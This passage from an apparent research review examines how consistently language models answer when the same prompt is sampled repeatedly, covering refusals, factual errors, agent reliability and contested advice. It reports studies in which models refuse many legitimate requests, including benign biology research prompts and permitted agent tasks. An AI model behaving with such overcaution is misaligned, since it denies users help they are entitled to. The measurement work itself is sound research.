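Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, kept temperatures separate and took many more samples of each prompt. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, first collecting three responses per prompt at temperature 0, as an ordinary benchmark might, and then 100 per prompt at the same temperature. Broadwater also collected smaller batches at 0.5 and 0.8.

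All four models failed at least some of the time. In the three-sample test, Gemma and GPT-OSS had almost the same safety scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Over 100 samples per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The breakdown of 9,000 responses from each model shows that they failed in different ways.

| Judge's label | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and coherent | 80.5% | 92.2% |
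| No clear refusal | 14.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmful | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gibberish | 0% | 6.1% |

Most of Gemma's failures were hedged or partial answers. The judge had instructions to count any response to a harmful request as a failure unless the model explicitly refused, even if the response was otherwise safe. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, which is defective but rarely dangerous. If only harmful responses count, the failure rates fall to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, a 4.2-fold difference. Gemma's rate is 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS under the broadest definition of failure, and 11 times if hedged answers count but incoherent text does not.

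Broadwater presents the gap between the two tests as a reason to sample more deeply. Taking more samples reveals prompts that fail only occasionally, but it doesn't change a model's expected score. The benchmark gives a safe response 1 point, an unclear refusal half a point and anything else 0, so the labels in the table imply a score of about 0.88 for Gemma, well below the 0.978 from the three-sample test. That earlier score came from 270 responses, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how the judge scored the responses.

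Temperature had little effect on three of the models, but GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Greedy decoding can trap a model in repetitive text, which may explain the gibberish. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical uses because they make verdicts more consistent, but Broadwater's result suggests that more consistent responses aren't always better.

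### One model behind two interfaces

Sampling a prompt many times through one interface can miss a difference between interfaces that would be obvious to users. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) tested models both on their public websites and through the API, the interface that developers' software uses. They asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration. They counted declining to give a number as a refusal, and regard it as the most defensible response.

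In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website, but through the API it gave the claim a score of 25 in all 20 runs. Its answer entropy was zero on each interface, so testing only one would have shown perfect consistency and missed the difference between what developers and website users received. The cause could be the hidden instructions that a website adds to each conversation, another safety layer or a different version of the model, and outsiders can't tell which.

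GPT-5.1 Chat's refusals varied within a single interface. Through the API at temperature 0, it refused in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February 2026. At these rates, one of two users would have been refused and the other not 42% of the time in November and 26% in February. With so few runs, the drop could easily be due to chance. The next versions of both models did not refuse at all.

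The audit covers one unusual request, and rating a claim is very different from helping someone cause harm, so we can't tell from it how common such gaps are. Still, it shows that a consistency test has to cover every interface through which people use a model.

### Stable averages and unstable prompts

The results in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seem to suggest the opposite, because refusals hardly changed when the researchers collected them again. They first sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and recorded features of each refusal, such as whether the model apologized, criticized the request or offered something safer. In August 2026 they repeated this with 13 of the models and 262 prompts, 138 of them from the original set. For those 138, the rates at which each model used each feature correlated at 0.975 between the two collections, and the average rate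 moved by only 3 percentage points.

These results describe how models refuse, but they don't show whether a model that refused a given prompt in May refused it again in August. The correlation is also less informative than the 3-point average change, because some features are much more common than others. About 90% of refusals were explicit and none contained a hedge. Any two collections that preserved such large differences would correlate strongly.

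A model's overall refusal rate can be stable even when whether it refuses a given prompt varies between samples. For a prompt that a model refuses with probability *p*, the disagreement rate between two independent samples is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table shows three models that each refuse 90% of the time over 1,000 prompts.

| How the model treats the 1,000 prompts | Average refusal rate | Prompts with a different verdict on a second run |
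|---|---|---|
| Always refuses 900, never refuses 100 | 90% | 0 |
| Always refuses 800, refuses 200 half the time | 90% | 100 |
| Refuses every prompt 90% of the time | 90% | 180 |

In the last row, about 90 prompts change from refusal to compliance and about 90 change the other way, so the total number of refusals typically moves by only about 13, or 1.3 percentage points. Adding more prompts makes the average steadier but doesn't make the answer to any single prompt more consistent. The same cancellation kept averages steady in the greedy reruns of *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, where the gap between a model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts moved by only 1 to 6 points.

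Researchers can tell the three models apart only if they sample each prompt more than once and keep the verdicts for each prompt separate.

### Newer models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at their default sampling settings. Each model received 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks once. Jordan then sent each model the prompts it had refused another four times, leaving out those that the benchmarks label harmful. A verdict counted only if two judge models agreed on it.

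Opus 5 refused at least once and answered at least once on 10.1% of these prompts, compared with 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure, a user who asked again after a refusal would usually have been refused again.

The design probably hides some instability. A prompt that a model refuses only 10% of the time had a 10% chance of being included, and if a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, four further samples will all be refusals about two times in three.

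The results also depend heavily on the rule for resolving disagreements between the judges, which disagree most often on borderline responses. Under different reasonable rules, the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%. Under the most permissive rule, all six models fall between 21.8% and 34.5%. Jordan therefore treats the figures as rough orders of magnitude and advises against using them to rank models.

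Some refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that screens requests, rather than from the model. Anthropic's classifier stopped 794 of the 7,664 prompts to Opus 5, and the model wrote 790 refusals, so about half of what a user would see as refusals came from the classifier. Jordan's repeat test covers only refusals that the model wrote. A company with a perfectly consistent model could still treat users inconsistently if the classifier or its settings varied.

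These studies suggest that frontier models are more consistent than the small ones Larsen tested, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Their percentages aren't comparable because Asif and colleagues measured agents under pressure from a simulated user, Jordan started from prompts that a model had already refused, and Larsen pooled results from different temperatures. Neither study of newer models includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable.

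### Should borderline requests get varying answers?

Someone might accept all this for clearly harmful requests but defend variation in borderline cases. If thoughtful people would split evenly on whether to help, a model that helps half the time reflects their disagreement. Varying the verdict also means that if one verdict is wrong, only some users receive it rather than all of them.

Suppose someone asks how investment fraudsters win their victims' trust. A full answer with a sample script might do 10 units of good by helping honest people recognize the trick, and 10 units of harm by helping fraudsters. A refusal does neither. Choosing between them by coin toss does 5 units of each on average, which is no better than refusing. Explaining the warning signs without the script might do 6 units of good and only 1 of harm. These numbers are invented, but choosing at random never does better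 on average than always giving the best available answer, which in this case may well be a partial one.

Refusing at random also favors people who keep asking, who don't necessarily deserve help more than others. If an assistant refuses a request half the time, someone who asks four times has a 94% chance of getting at least one full answer, compared with 50% for someone who asks once. Random refusals also lack the deterrent effect of random tax inspections, which work because an inspection can be costly and the taxpayer can't ask for another draw.

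A consistent mistake is easier to find and correct than an intermittent one. A tester who tries a request once will notice a wrongful refusal that happens every time, but will probably miss one that happens in 5% of samples. A developer who doesn't know which policy is better will learn more from a planned comparison than from accidental variation that nobody records.

Li and colleagues cite user studies in which people rated a partial answer, which gave safe general information but held back the actionable details, higher than a bare refusal. Those studies didn't compare giving a partial answer every time with giving a mixture of full answers and refusals, so the case against the mixture rests mainly on the argument above.

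Some requests leave no useful option between complying and refusing. For example, an agent either sends a payment or doesn't. In these cases, the model should take the better action every time. If both actions are equally good, always choosing the same one has no downside and makes the model predictable. The wording can still vary, since a developer can settle whether to refuse before sampling the rest of the response.

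Measurements need a separate class for partial answers. Larsen's three verdicts allow for this, but Broadwater's definition of failure does not, so a model that gave the same careful partial answer in every sample could fail 100% of the time.

### Consistent refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has a disagreement rate of zero and a perfect stability index. Consistency is therefore of little value unless the decisions are also correct, and harmless requests need the same repeated testing as harmful ones.

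Some models often refuse legitimate requests. In *RefusalBench* (2026), models' refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate research questions. GPT-5.5 refused these legitimate prompts slightly more often (57.9%) than the riskier, borderline ones (51.9%).

In Jordan's first round of sampling, refusal rates depended heavily on the test set. The six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an established set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, and between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in the newer FalseReject set. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 26.3% of the FalseReject prompts, and its low figure for mixed verdicts suggests that many of those refusals would recur, which a developer who looked only at consistency would count as a success.

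Suppose one model refuses every prompt 99% of the time, harmful or not, while another refuses each harmful prompt 95% of the time and each harmless one 3% of the time. The first model has a disagreement rate of 2% on both groups, while the second has rates of 9.5% on harmful prompts and 5.8% on harmless ones. The second model looks worse on consistency but is far more useful, although its 5% failure rate on harmful prompts still needs to come down. To show both facts, a developer has to report the refusal rate alongside the disagreement rate, separately for harmful and harmless prompts.

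Asif and colleagues come close to such a test by pairing prohibited tasks with similar permitted ones and counting unnecessary refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 7% of the permitted tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 17%. But their ten-run measure counts only unsafe actions. Applying it to the permitted tasks would show how many an agent refuses on some runs and completes on others.

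## Facts and problem solving

The year a bridge opened doesn't depend on who asks. If an assistant tells one user 1904 and another 1906, at least one answer is wrong, and neither user can tell from the response whether it is theirs. The inconsistency itself can also cause trouble. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues point out in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) that in many countries a company that answers identical customer questions differently may face claims of deception or discrimination. They add that doctors would distrust a system that read the same X-ray in two ways.

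### Telling every user how sure the model is

Suppose a model answers 1904 in 70% of samples and 1906 in 30%, and that these percentages match each year's chance of being right. Out of ten users, about seven will be told 1904 and three 1906, each as fact. Always answering 1904 would make the model right more often, but all ten users would get a 70% guess stated as confidently as an answer that is almost certainly right. The model should instead tell all of them "probably 1904, but possibly 1906".

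The warning helps users decide when to check an answer. Suppose a wrong date wastes 10 minutes of a user's time and looking it up takes 1 minute. Relying on an answer that is 70% likely to be right wastes 3 minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile, but relying on one that is 99% likely to be right wastes only 0.1 minutes. If half the questions are of each kind and the model sounds equally sure of them all, the user does best to check everything, which takes 1 minute per question. If the model states its confidence, the user can check only the 70% answers, and the average time lost falls to 0.55 minutes.

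Adding hedges to a model's claims doesn't make the claims consistent. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that draws a response, splits it into assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each one and adds matching hedges. The method deliberately doesn't change how often the model makes each assertion, so a model trained this way could tell seven users "probably 1904" and three "possibly 1906". All ten are warned that the answer is uncertain, but three still get the less likely year. To treat them alike, the model has to weigh both years in every response. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses prompts instead, one of which tells the model that it recently made an overconfident decision that led to a mistake or loss. Such a prompt can make a model sound more cautious, but this helps only if the model is cautious about the answers most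 likely to be wrong.

The simplest way to force agreement is to lower the temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues asked models each question in MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ten times, and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers matched. These are their results for the small open model Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Temperature | Consistent | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Average accuracy |
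|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 61.6% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 49% | 12% | 63.4% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 58% | 22% | 64.5% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made the model consistent on about 30% more of the questions, but it was wrong on half of these. Accuracy rose by only 3 points. Someone who took agreement between samples as a sign of truth would have accepted three times as many wrong answers at the lower temperature. Larger models were more consistent, but they also repeated errors. Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 94 to 98% of questions, depending on the temperature, and consistently wrong on 16 to 18%.

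### When a model agrees with itself

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and sampled five answers to each question from each model. The six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of the 77 questions in a recent official test and on 89 to 95% of 1,037 older questions. The two small models did so on only 22% and 38% of the questions in the official test.

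Ku also tried majority voting, which takes several samples and returns the most common answer. It helped little, which Ku attributes to the larger models usually repeating a wrong answer in all five samples. On the official test, the six models gave 17 wrong first answers in total, and voting corrected five.

Results on the older questions were less extreme. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 of them, and voting corrected 18 of those without making any right answers wrong. Agreement between GPT-5's five answers was a good sign on this test. The answers were unanimous on about 962 questions and split on about 75, so the first answer was wrong on at most 1% of the unanimous questions and at least 24% of the split ones.

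Voting across samples makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be the final one. With two possible answers and five independent samples, it raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. It can't correct an error that appears in every sample.

Agreement among samples was a much weaker sign of correctness on harder questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 members of a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each member sampled 50 answers per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Ding measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.20 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

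GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, had the weakest correlation. On GPQA, it reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases. Its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so keeping only the high-agreement answers would have improved accuracy only slightly.

Some of this agreement reflected the order of the answer options more than the science. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of them. Sampling one prompt repeatedly can't reveal a preference for certain positions, because the options are always in the same order.

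GPT-4.1 is an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, and the answer key may be wrong for a few GPQA questions. Agreement seems to be a better sign that an answer is correct when the model reasons first. When the smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning before answering, its error rate on high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. Ding also ran a smaller check on newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

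Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, counted how often models gave the same answer every time and, separately, how often they gave the same correct answer every time. The models read a contract and decided whether it supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention the matter. Each model judged one statement per contract 12 times, three times for each of four versions of the request. The versions differed in which other statements they included and which labels the model had to give. The table shows the results for 93 contracts.

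| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Correct every time | Same wrong answer every time | Share of unanimous answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 84 | 67 | 17 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 | 66 | 11 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 | 64 | 8 | 89% |

Jev, a cheap system that chooses among fixed answers, was the most consistent but also had the most persistent errors, with 17. In 13 of them, Jev classified the statement as addressed by the contract every time, when it wasn't. Taking a majority vote over three calls tripled the cost and changed the models' accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

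### Using disagreement to find unsupported claims

Disagreement between samples can be a useful warning even where agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true. A model that knows little about a minor painter may name a different birthplace in each sample. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used such disagreement to detect made-up answers, with a measure called semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) explains that the method draws several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. The entropy over these groups is the answer entropy defined earlier, with responses sorted into classes by meaning.

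Suppose an assistant is asked ten times where a painter was born, and it answers Ghent four times, Bruges three times, Antwerp twice and Liège once. The entropy over the places named is 1.85 bits, equivalent to about 3.6 equally likely answers, so the user should not rely on any one of them. If the assistant answers Ghent all ten times in different words, the entropy is zero, even if Ghent is wrong.

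Long responses contain many claims, so they need a finer comparison. *HalluScan* (2026) draws five responses, splits each into claims, and divides the number of claims that two responses share by the number that appear in either. Two biographies with eight claims each, six of them shared, together contain ten different claims and score 0.6. A low score doesn't always mean that a claim is false, because the score also falls when one biography leaves out a true fact that the other includes.

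Asking a model the same question several times can expose some errors that look confident in a single response. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine open models at the point where each committed to an answer. In 16 to 47% of the wrong outputs, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 20%. If each new sample had a 20% chance of being right, ten samples would have an 89% chance of including the right answer.

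The method misses errors that the model makes every time. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Farquhar and colleagues themselves treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer. They then measured how often a detector rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where guessing would score 50%. Semantic entropy scored 82 to 92% on errors that varied, but only 36 to 54% on self-consistent errors.

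The second result follows almost directly from the definition, because an error that every sample repeats has an entropy of zero and so can't look more suspicious than any right answer. Other detectors also did worse on these errors, which is more informative. A classifier that used the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B scored 92% on varying errors in science questions and 79% on self-consistent ones. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found confidently repeated errors harder to detect, both by comparing samples and by using signals from within a single generation.

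Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but self-consistent errors did not. The largest models they tested had 70 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024. If the pattern holds for today's models, resampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

A second model can help detect repeated errors because it often avoids the first model's mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated a wrong answer, and combining evidence from both models' internal states improved detection. But two models that agree may both be making the same mistake. In Ding's results, when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected by chance.

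In long responses, one invented fact can make the next look better supported. If a biography wrongly says that a chemist studied in Leiden, a Leiden professor becomes a natural choice of teacher. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) used four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to compare the first invented claim in a run with those that directly followed it. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for the later claims, although they were nearly four times as numerous.

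### Different routes to the same result

When a problem has one right answer, a model can still use different valid methods to reach it, as with the two ways of counting the divisors of 196. But the reasons it gives should be the ones that support its answer.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, which have a settled answer, unlike many clinical decisions. Each model chose an answer and listed the clinical factors behind it. On average, two models agreed on 81% of the answers, but their lists of factors overlapped by only 8.8%. The lists also differed greatly between repeated runs of the same model. Some of this variety is harmless, because several findings can point to the same diagnosis. But a doctor who checks an answer by reading the reasons may get different reasons each time.

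The researchers then removed each factor from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23% of the time, so most factors were not necessary to it. The more consistently a model answered a question, the less often removing a factor changed its answer, with a correlation of −0.47. The researchers suggest that consistent answers may come from stable shortcuts. A simpler explanation for at least part of the correlation is that a model whose answers vary will sometimes change its answer by chance when asked again, which makes the removed factor look important. Asking the unchanged question again and subtracting the changes that occur anyway would separate the two explanations.

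### One success in k attempts, or success in all k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at a problem. Pass^k is the chance of success in all *k* attempts, as in OpenAI's 4/4 reliability test. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. The pass@k formula also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts, with *p* as the chance that any one answer is harmful.

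For *p* = 0.7 and *k* = 5, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so the chance of at least one success is 99.8%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

| Attempts | At least one success | All succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 17% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 0.08% |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) interprets a large gap between the measures as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. Whether that is a problem depends on what happens to the failed attempts.

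When a model is searching for a proof or a working program, failed attempts do little harm because a proof checker or a set of tests can reject them. Suppose one model always solves the same 70% of problems and always fails on the rest, while another has an independent 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The first model does better if each gets one attempt. With five attempts and a reliable checker, the first model still solves 70%, but the second solves about 97%. Repetition helps only if the attempts differ, and a low temperature can make them too similar.

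*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the gap between a model's success rate with one attempt and with several (pass@k) reveals solutions that the model can produce but doesn't produce consistently. Further training may make these solutions more frequent, although pass@k doesn't predict how well that training will work. Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of answers that a search relies on.

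When no perfect checker is available, the system needs another way to choose among its attempts. Ku trained a small model to score the reasoning in its own attempts and pick the best of five. On the 77-question LSAT, a single attempt got 40 right, majority voting got 43, and the scorer got 49. This was a pilot with one model, but it shows how a scorer can find a right answer that most of the attempts missed.

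Failures are much more serious when an agent acts on a company's records. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt succeeded only if it left the records in the right state, with no missing or extra changes.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
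|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks completed on every attempt was more than twice as high for Astra. On the tasks that each model did not always complete, Astra succeeded in about 21% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks, so it could be a good choice for a company that can test each result and discard the failures. Astra is safer if the first attempt goes straight into the company's records.

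The researchers reset the records before every attempt, which a real company usually can't do. If an agent refunds the wrong order, a second attempt starts with that mistake already made. Many failed attempts also ended normally after valid actions, so nothing in the process would have prompted a retry.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show which tasks it solves every time, so it helps to measure each task separately. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs or never. A company could give the agent the tasks in the first group and leave the rest to staff.

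### Agents that take different actions

Agents can also vary in the actions they take before answering. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. The agents could search for a document, retrieve it or give a final answer. At a temperature of 0.7, the average number of different action sequences per ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

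Models made more mistakes on questions where they varied more. When a model used no more than two different sequences for a question, it was right 82 to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 41 to 65% when it used four or more. Difficulty explains much of this, because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship weakened for all four models and disappeared for Claude.

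On the 36 hardest questions, three of the four models at first seemed to do slightly worse when they were consistent. Mehta traces this to the scoring, which rejected correct answers written in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". The same scoring determined which questions counted as hard, so a question that every model answered correctly but in the wrong form would have looked like a hard question with consistent errors. Under a more permissive scoring rule, all four models did better when they were consistent, by 9 to 16 percentage points.

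On the hard questions, a model behaved consistently in 61 cases, and the original scoring marked 52 of them wrong. Mehta estimates that about 70% of those 52 were genuine errors. Variation sometimes led to the right answer. In 27 of the 69 cases with four or more sequences, at least one of the ten runs was correct.

Making the agents more consistent did not make them more accurate. In a small test with 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the average number of different sequences Claude produced from 1.7 to 1.0, but its accuracy was 85% at both settings.

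Majority voting over three runs added at most 2 points of accuracy. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. They were right on 87 to 88% of the questions they answered, but they answered only 54 to 62% of them. GPT-5, for example, answered 55% of the questions and got 88% of those right. Its overall accuracy of 80% implies that about 69% of the answers it withheld would also have been right. A user might prefer to see those answers with a warning.

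A developer can't base the wording of that warning only on the model's own estimate. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their confidence after each run, and the ratings separated right from wrong answers little better than guessing. They scored 48 to 55% on the measure that Tan and colleagues used, while agreement between runs scored 65 to 74%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rate their confidence more accurately. For now, agreement between answers is better evidence for a developer who wants an assistant to say "about 70% sure" in every sample, provided the developer also checks how often unanimous answers to similar questions are wrong.

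## Advice on contested questions

Sensible people disagree about whether parents should pay a teenager for good grades. Neither answer is simply right, so developers can't use agreement between samples to find the right one. They have to decide which view or views each user should see.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for AI models. An Overton-pluralistic model includes every reasonable answer in its response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

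Suppose 60% of parents oppose paying for grades and 40% support it, and ten people ask an assistant what to do.

| Kind of pluralism | What the ten users see | Answer entropy for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | All ten see the case for paying and the case against it | 0 bits |
| Steerable | Users who ask for a perspective get an answer from that perspective | 0 bits |
| Distributional | On average, six see only advice not to pay and four see only advice to pay | 0.97 bits |

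The Overton approach lets every user compare the arguments before deciding. Its main drawback is the risk of false balance. If 95 out of 100 specialists favor one treatment, two paragraphs of equal length suggest an even split. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues propose collecting people's answers, polling those people on which answers are reasonable, and setting a minimum level of support. They also suggest including each answer's level of support in the response. In the example, the assistant could tell all ten users that about 60% of parents oppose paying.

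Steerability suits people who already know what they value and want help applying it. A parent who believes that children should study for its own sake may want ideas that fit this belief, not another debate about it. The main drawback is that users may hear only what they already think. A model may also reduce a group to a stereotype when a user asks for that group's view. And steerability doesn't settle what to tell users who don't ask for any perspective.

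Models also adopt perspectives that nobody requested. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave several models a short biography of the user, followed by survey questions on contested political topics. The biographies mentioned the user's politics but did not ask for answers to match. Describing the user as liberal instead of conservative moved the answers toward the liberal side by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. For six open models, the shift ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points.

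Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population. If 40% of parents support paying for grades, a researcher who tests a draft survey on 1,000 simulated parents needs about 400 of them to support it. A model that always gives the majority view would make parents look unanimous. Matching the population's distribution of views also keeps minority views from disappearing across many responses.

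The main drawback of distributional sampling for advice is that each user sees one view and can't tell that another sample might have given a different one. In the example, two users get opposite advice 48% of the time, and someone who asks three times still has a 28% chance of seeing only one side. An Overton response that includes the 60% figure gives every user the information that distributional sampling spreads across many responses.

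The developer must also choose which population the model's answers should match, and answers that match the whole population can still misrepresent groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' views still produces the correct overall 50/50 split.

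### Close calls in medicine

Doctors often face decisions on which their colleagues would reasonably differ. For *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025), Landon, Savage and colleagues wrote four such cases, in which guidelines give limited direction or the evidence doesn't cover the exact situation. They ran each case five times on each of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenEvidence, which specializes in medicine. Each run used a fresh session and the default settings. The table totals their reported results for each model.

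| Decision | Models that mostly said yes | "Yes" in 30 responses | Models with the same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give blood to a heart-failure patient just below the usual threshold | 4 of 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Restart a blood thinner before discharge after a bleeding ulcer | 3 of 6 | 17 | 2 |
| Send home a pneumonia patient whose kidney test has slightly worsened | 3 of 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Give a temporary blood thinner around a procedure | 1 of 6 | 5 | 4 |

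Of the 24 combinations of model and case, 12 produced the same recommendation every time, six split four to one, and six split three to two. The widely quoted finding that models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time refers to the three-to-two splits. Across all 120 responses, 15% differed from the model's majority recommendation for that case.

Five runs can miss occasional reversals, since a model that recommends transfusion 90% of the time has a 59% chance of doing so in all five. On the other hand, Landon and colleagues counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, so some reversals may have been between two weak preferences.

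One could defend this variation because doctors also disagree about these cases, so a patient might well get different treatment at another hospital. There is also some sign that models vary more in harder cases. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, recommendations were fully consistent across three runs in 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. They varied more for colorectal cancer, where they also agreed less often with the hospital's specialists.

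But a model's answers may not divide the way doctors' opinions do. When asked whether to send the pneumonia patient home, GPT-4o answered yes in all five runs and GPT-o1 answered no in all five. A doctor who repeated the question to either model would have concluded that the case was clear. Landon and colleagues didn't survey doctors on the four cases, so their results can't show whether any model matched medical opinion. Some of the variation came from error, since Gemini consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury.

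Disagreement between doctors is also easier to interpret than disagreement between a model's samples. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* points out that clinicians may reasonably reach different conclusions depending on their specialty, but they can explain their reasoning and put the difference in context. When a model gives opposite advice in two samples, the patient, the evidence and the adviser are the same, so none of them explains the difference.

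None of the six models explicitly told the user that the case was uncertain, so a user would have needed several responses to notice that the recommendations disagreed. Landon and colleagues advise doctors to consider asking again or trying more than one model. But if a model's recommendations split 60/40, a second response agrees with the first 52% of the time, so asking just one more time often gives false reassurance. OpenEvidence, the most consistent of the six, gave the same recommendation every time on all four cases, in a concise and authoritative style that left users just as unaware that the decision was close.

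Newer models also change their advice. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* tested four models on 107 cancer cases, submitting each case four times to each model. On average, later treatment recommendations differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2, 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini was the most consistent, but it did not clearly agree with doctors more often. It matched the specialist team's decision in 72 cases, compared with 78 for GPT-4o.

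### How much financial advice varies

Financial advice often takes the form of an amount, so answers can differ by a little or a lot. When Choukhmane and colleagues repeated their queries, the median standard deviation was $3,220 for annual spending and 6.5 percentage points for the share of savings in equities. For someone with $50,000 saved, 6.5 points is $3,250. If the answers follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, two users who send the same prompt will on average get equity shares about 7 points apart. Half the respondents' prompts produced more variation than these medians.

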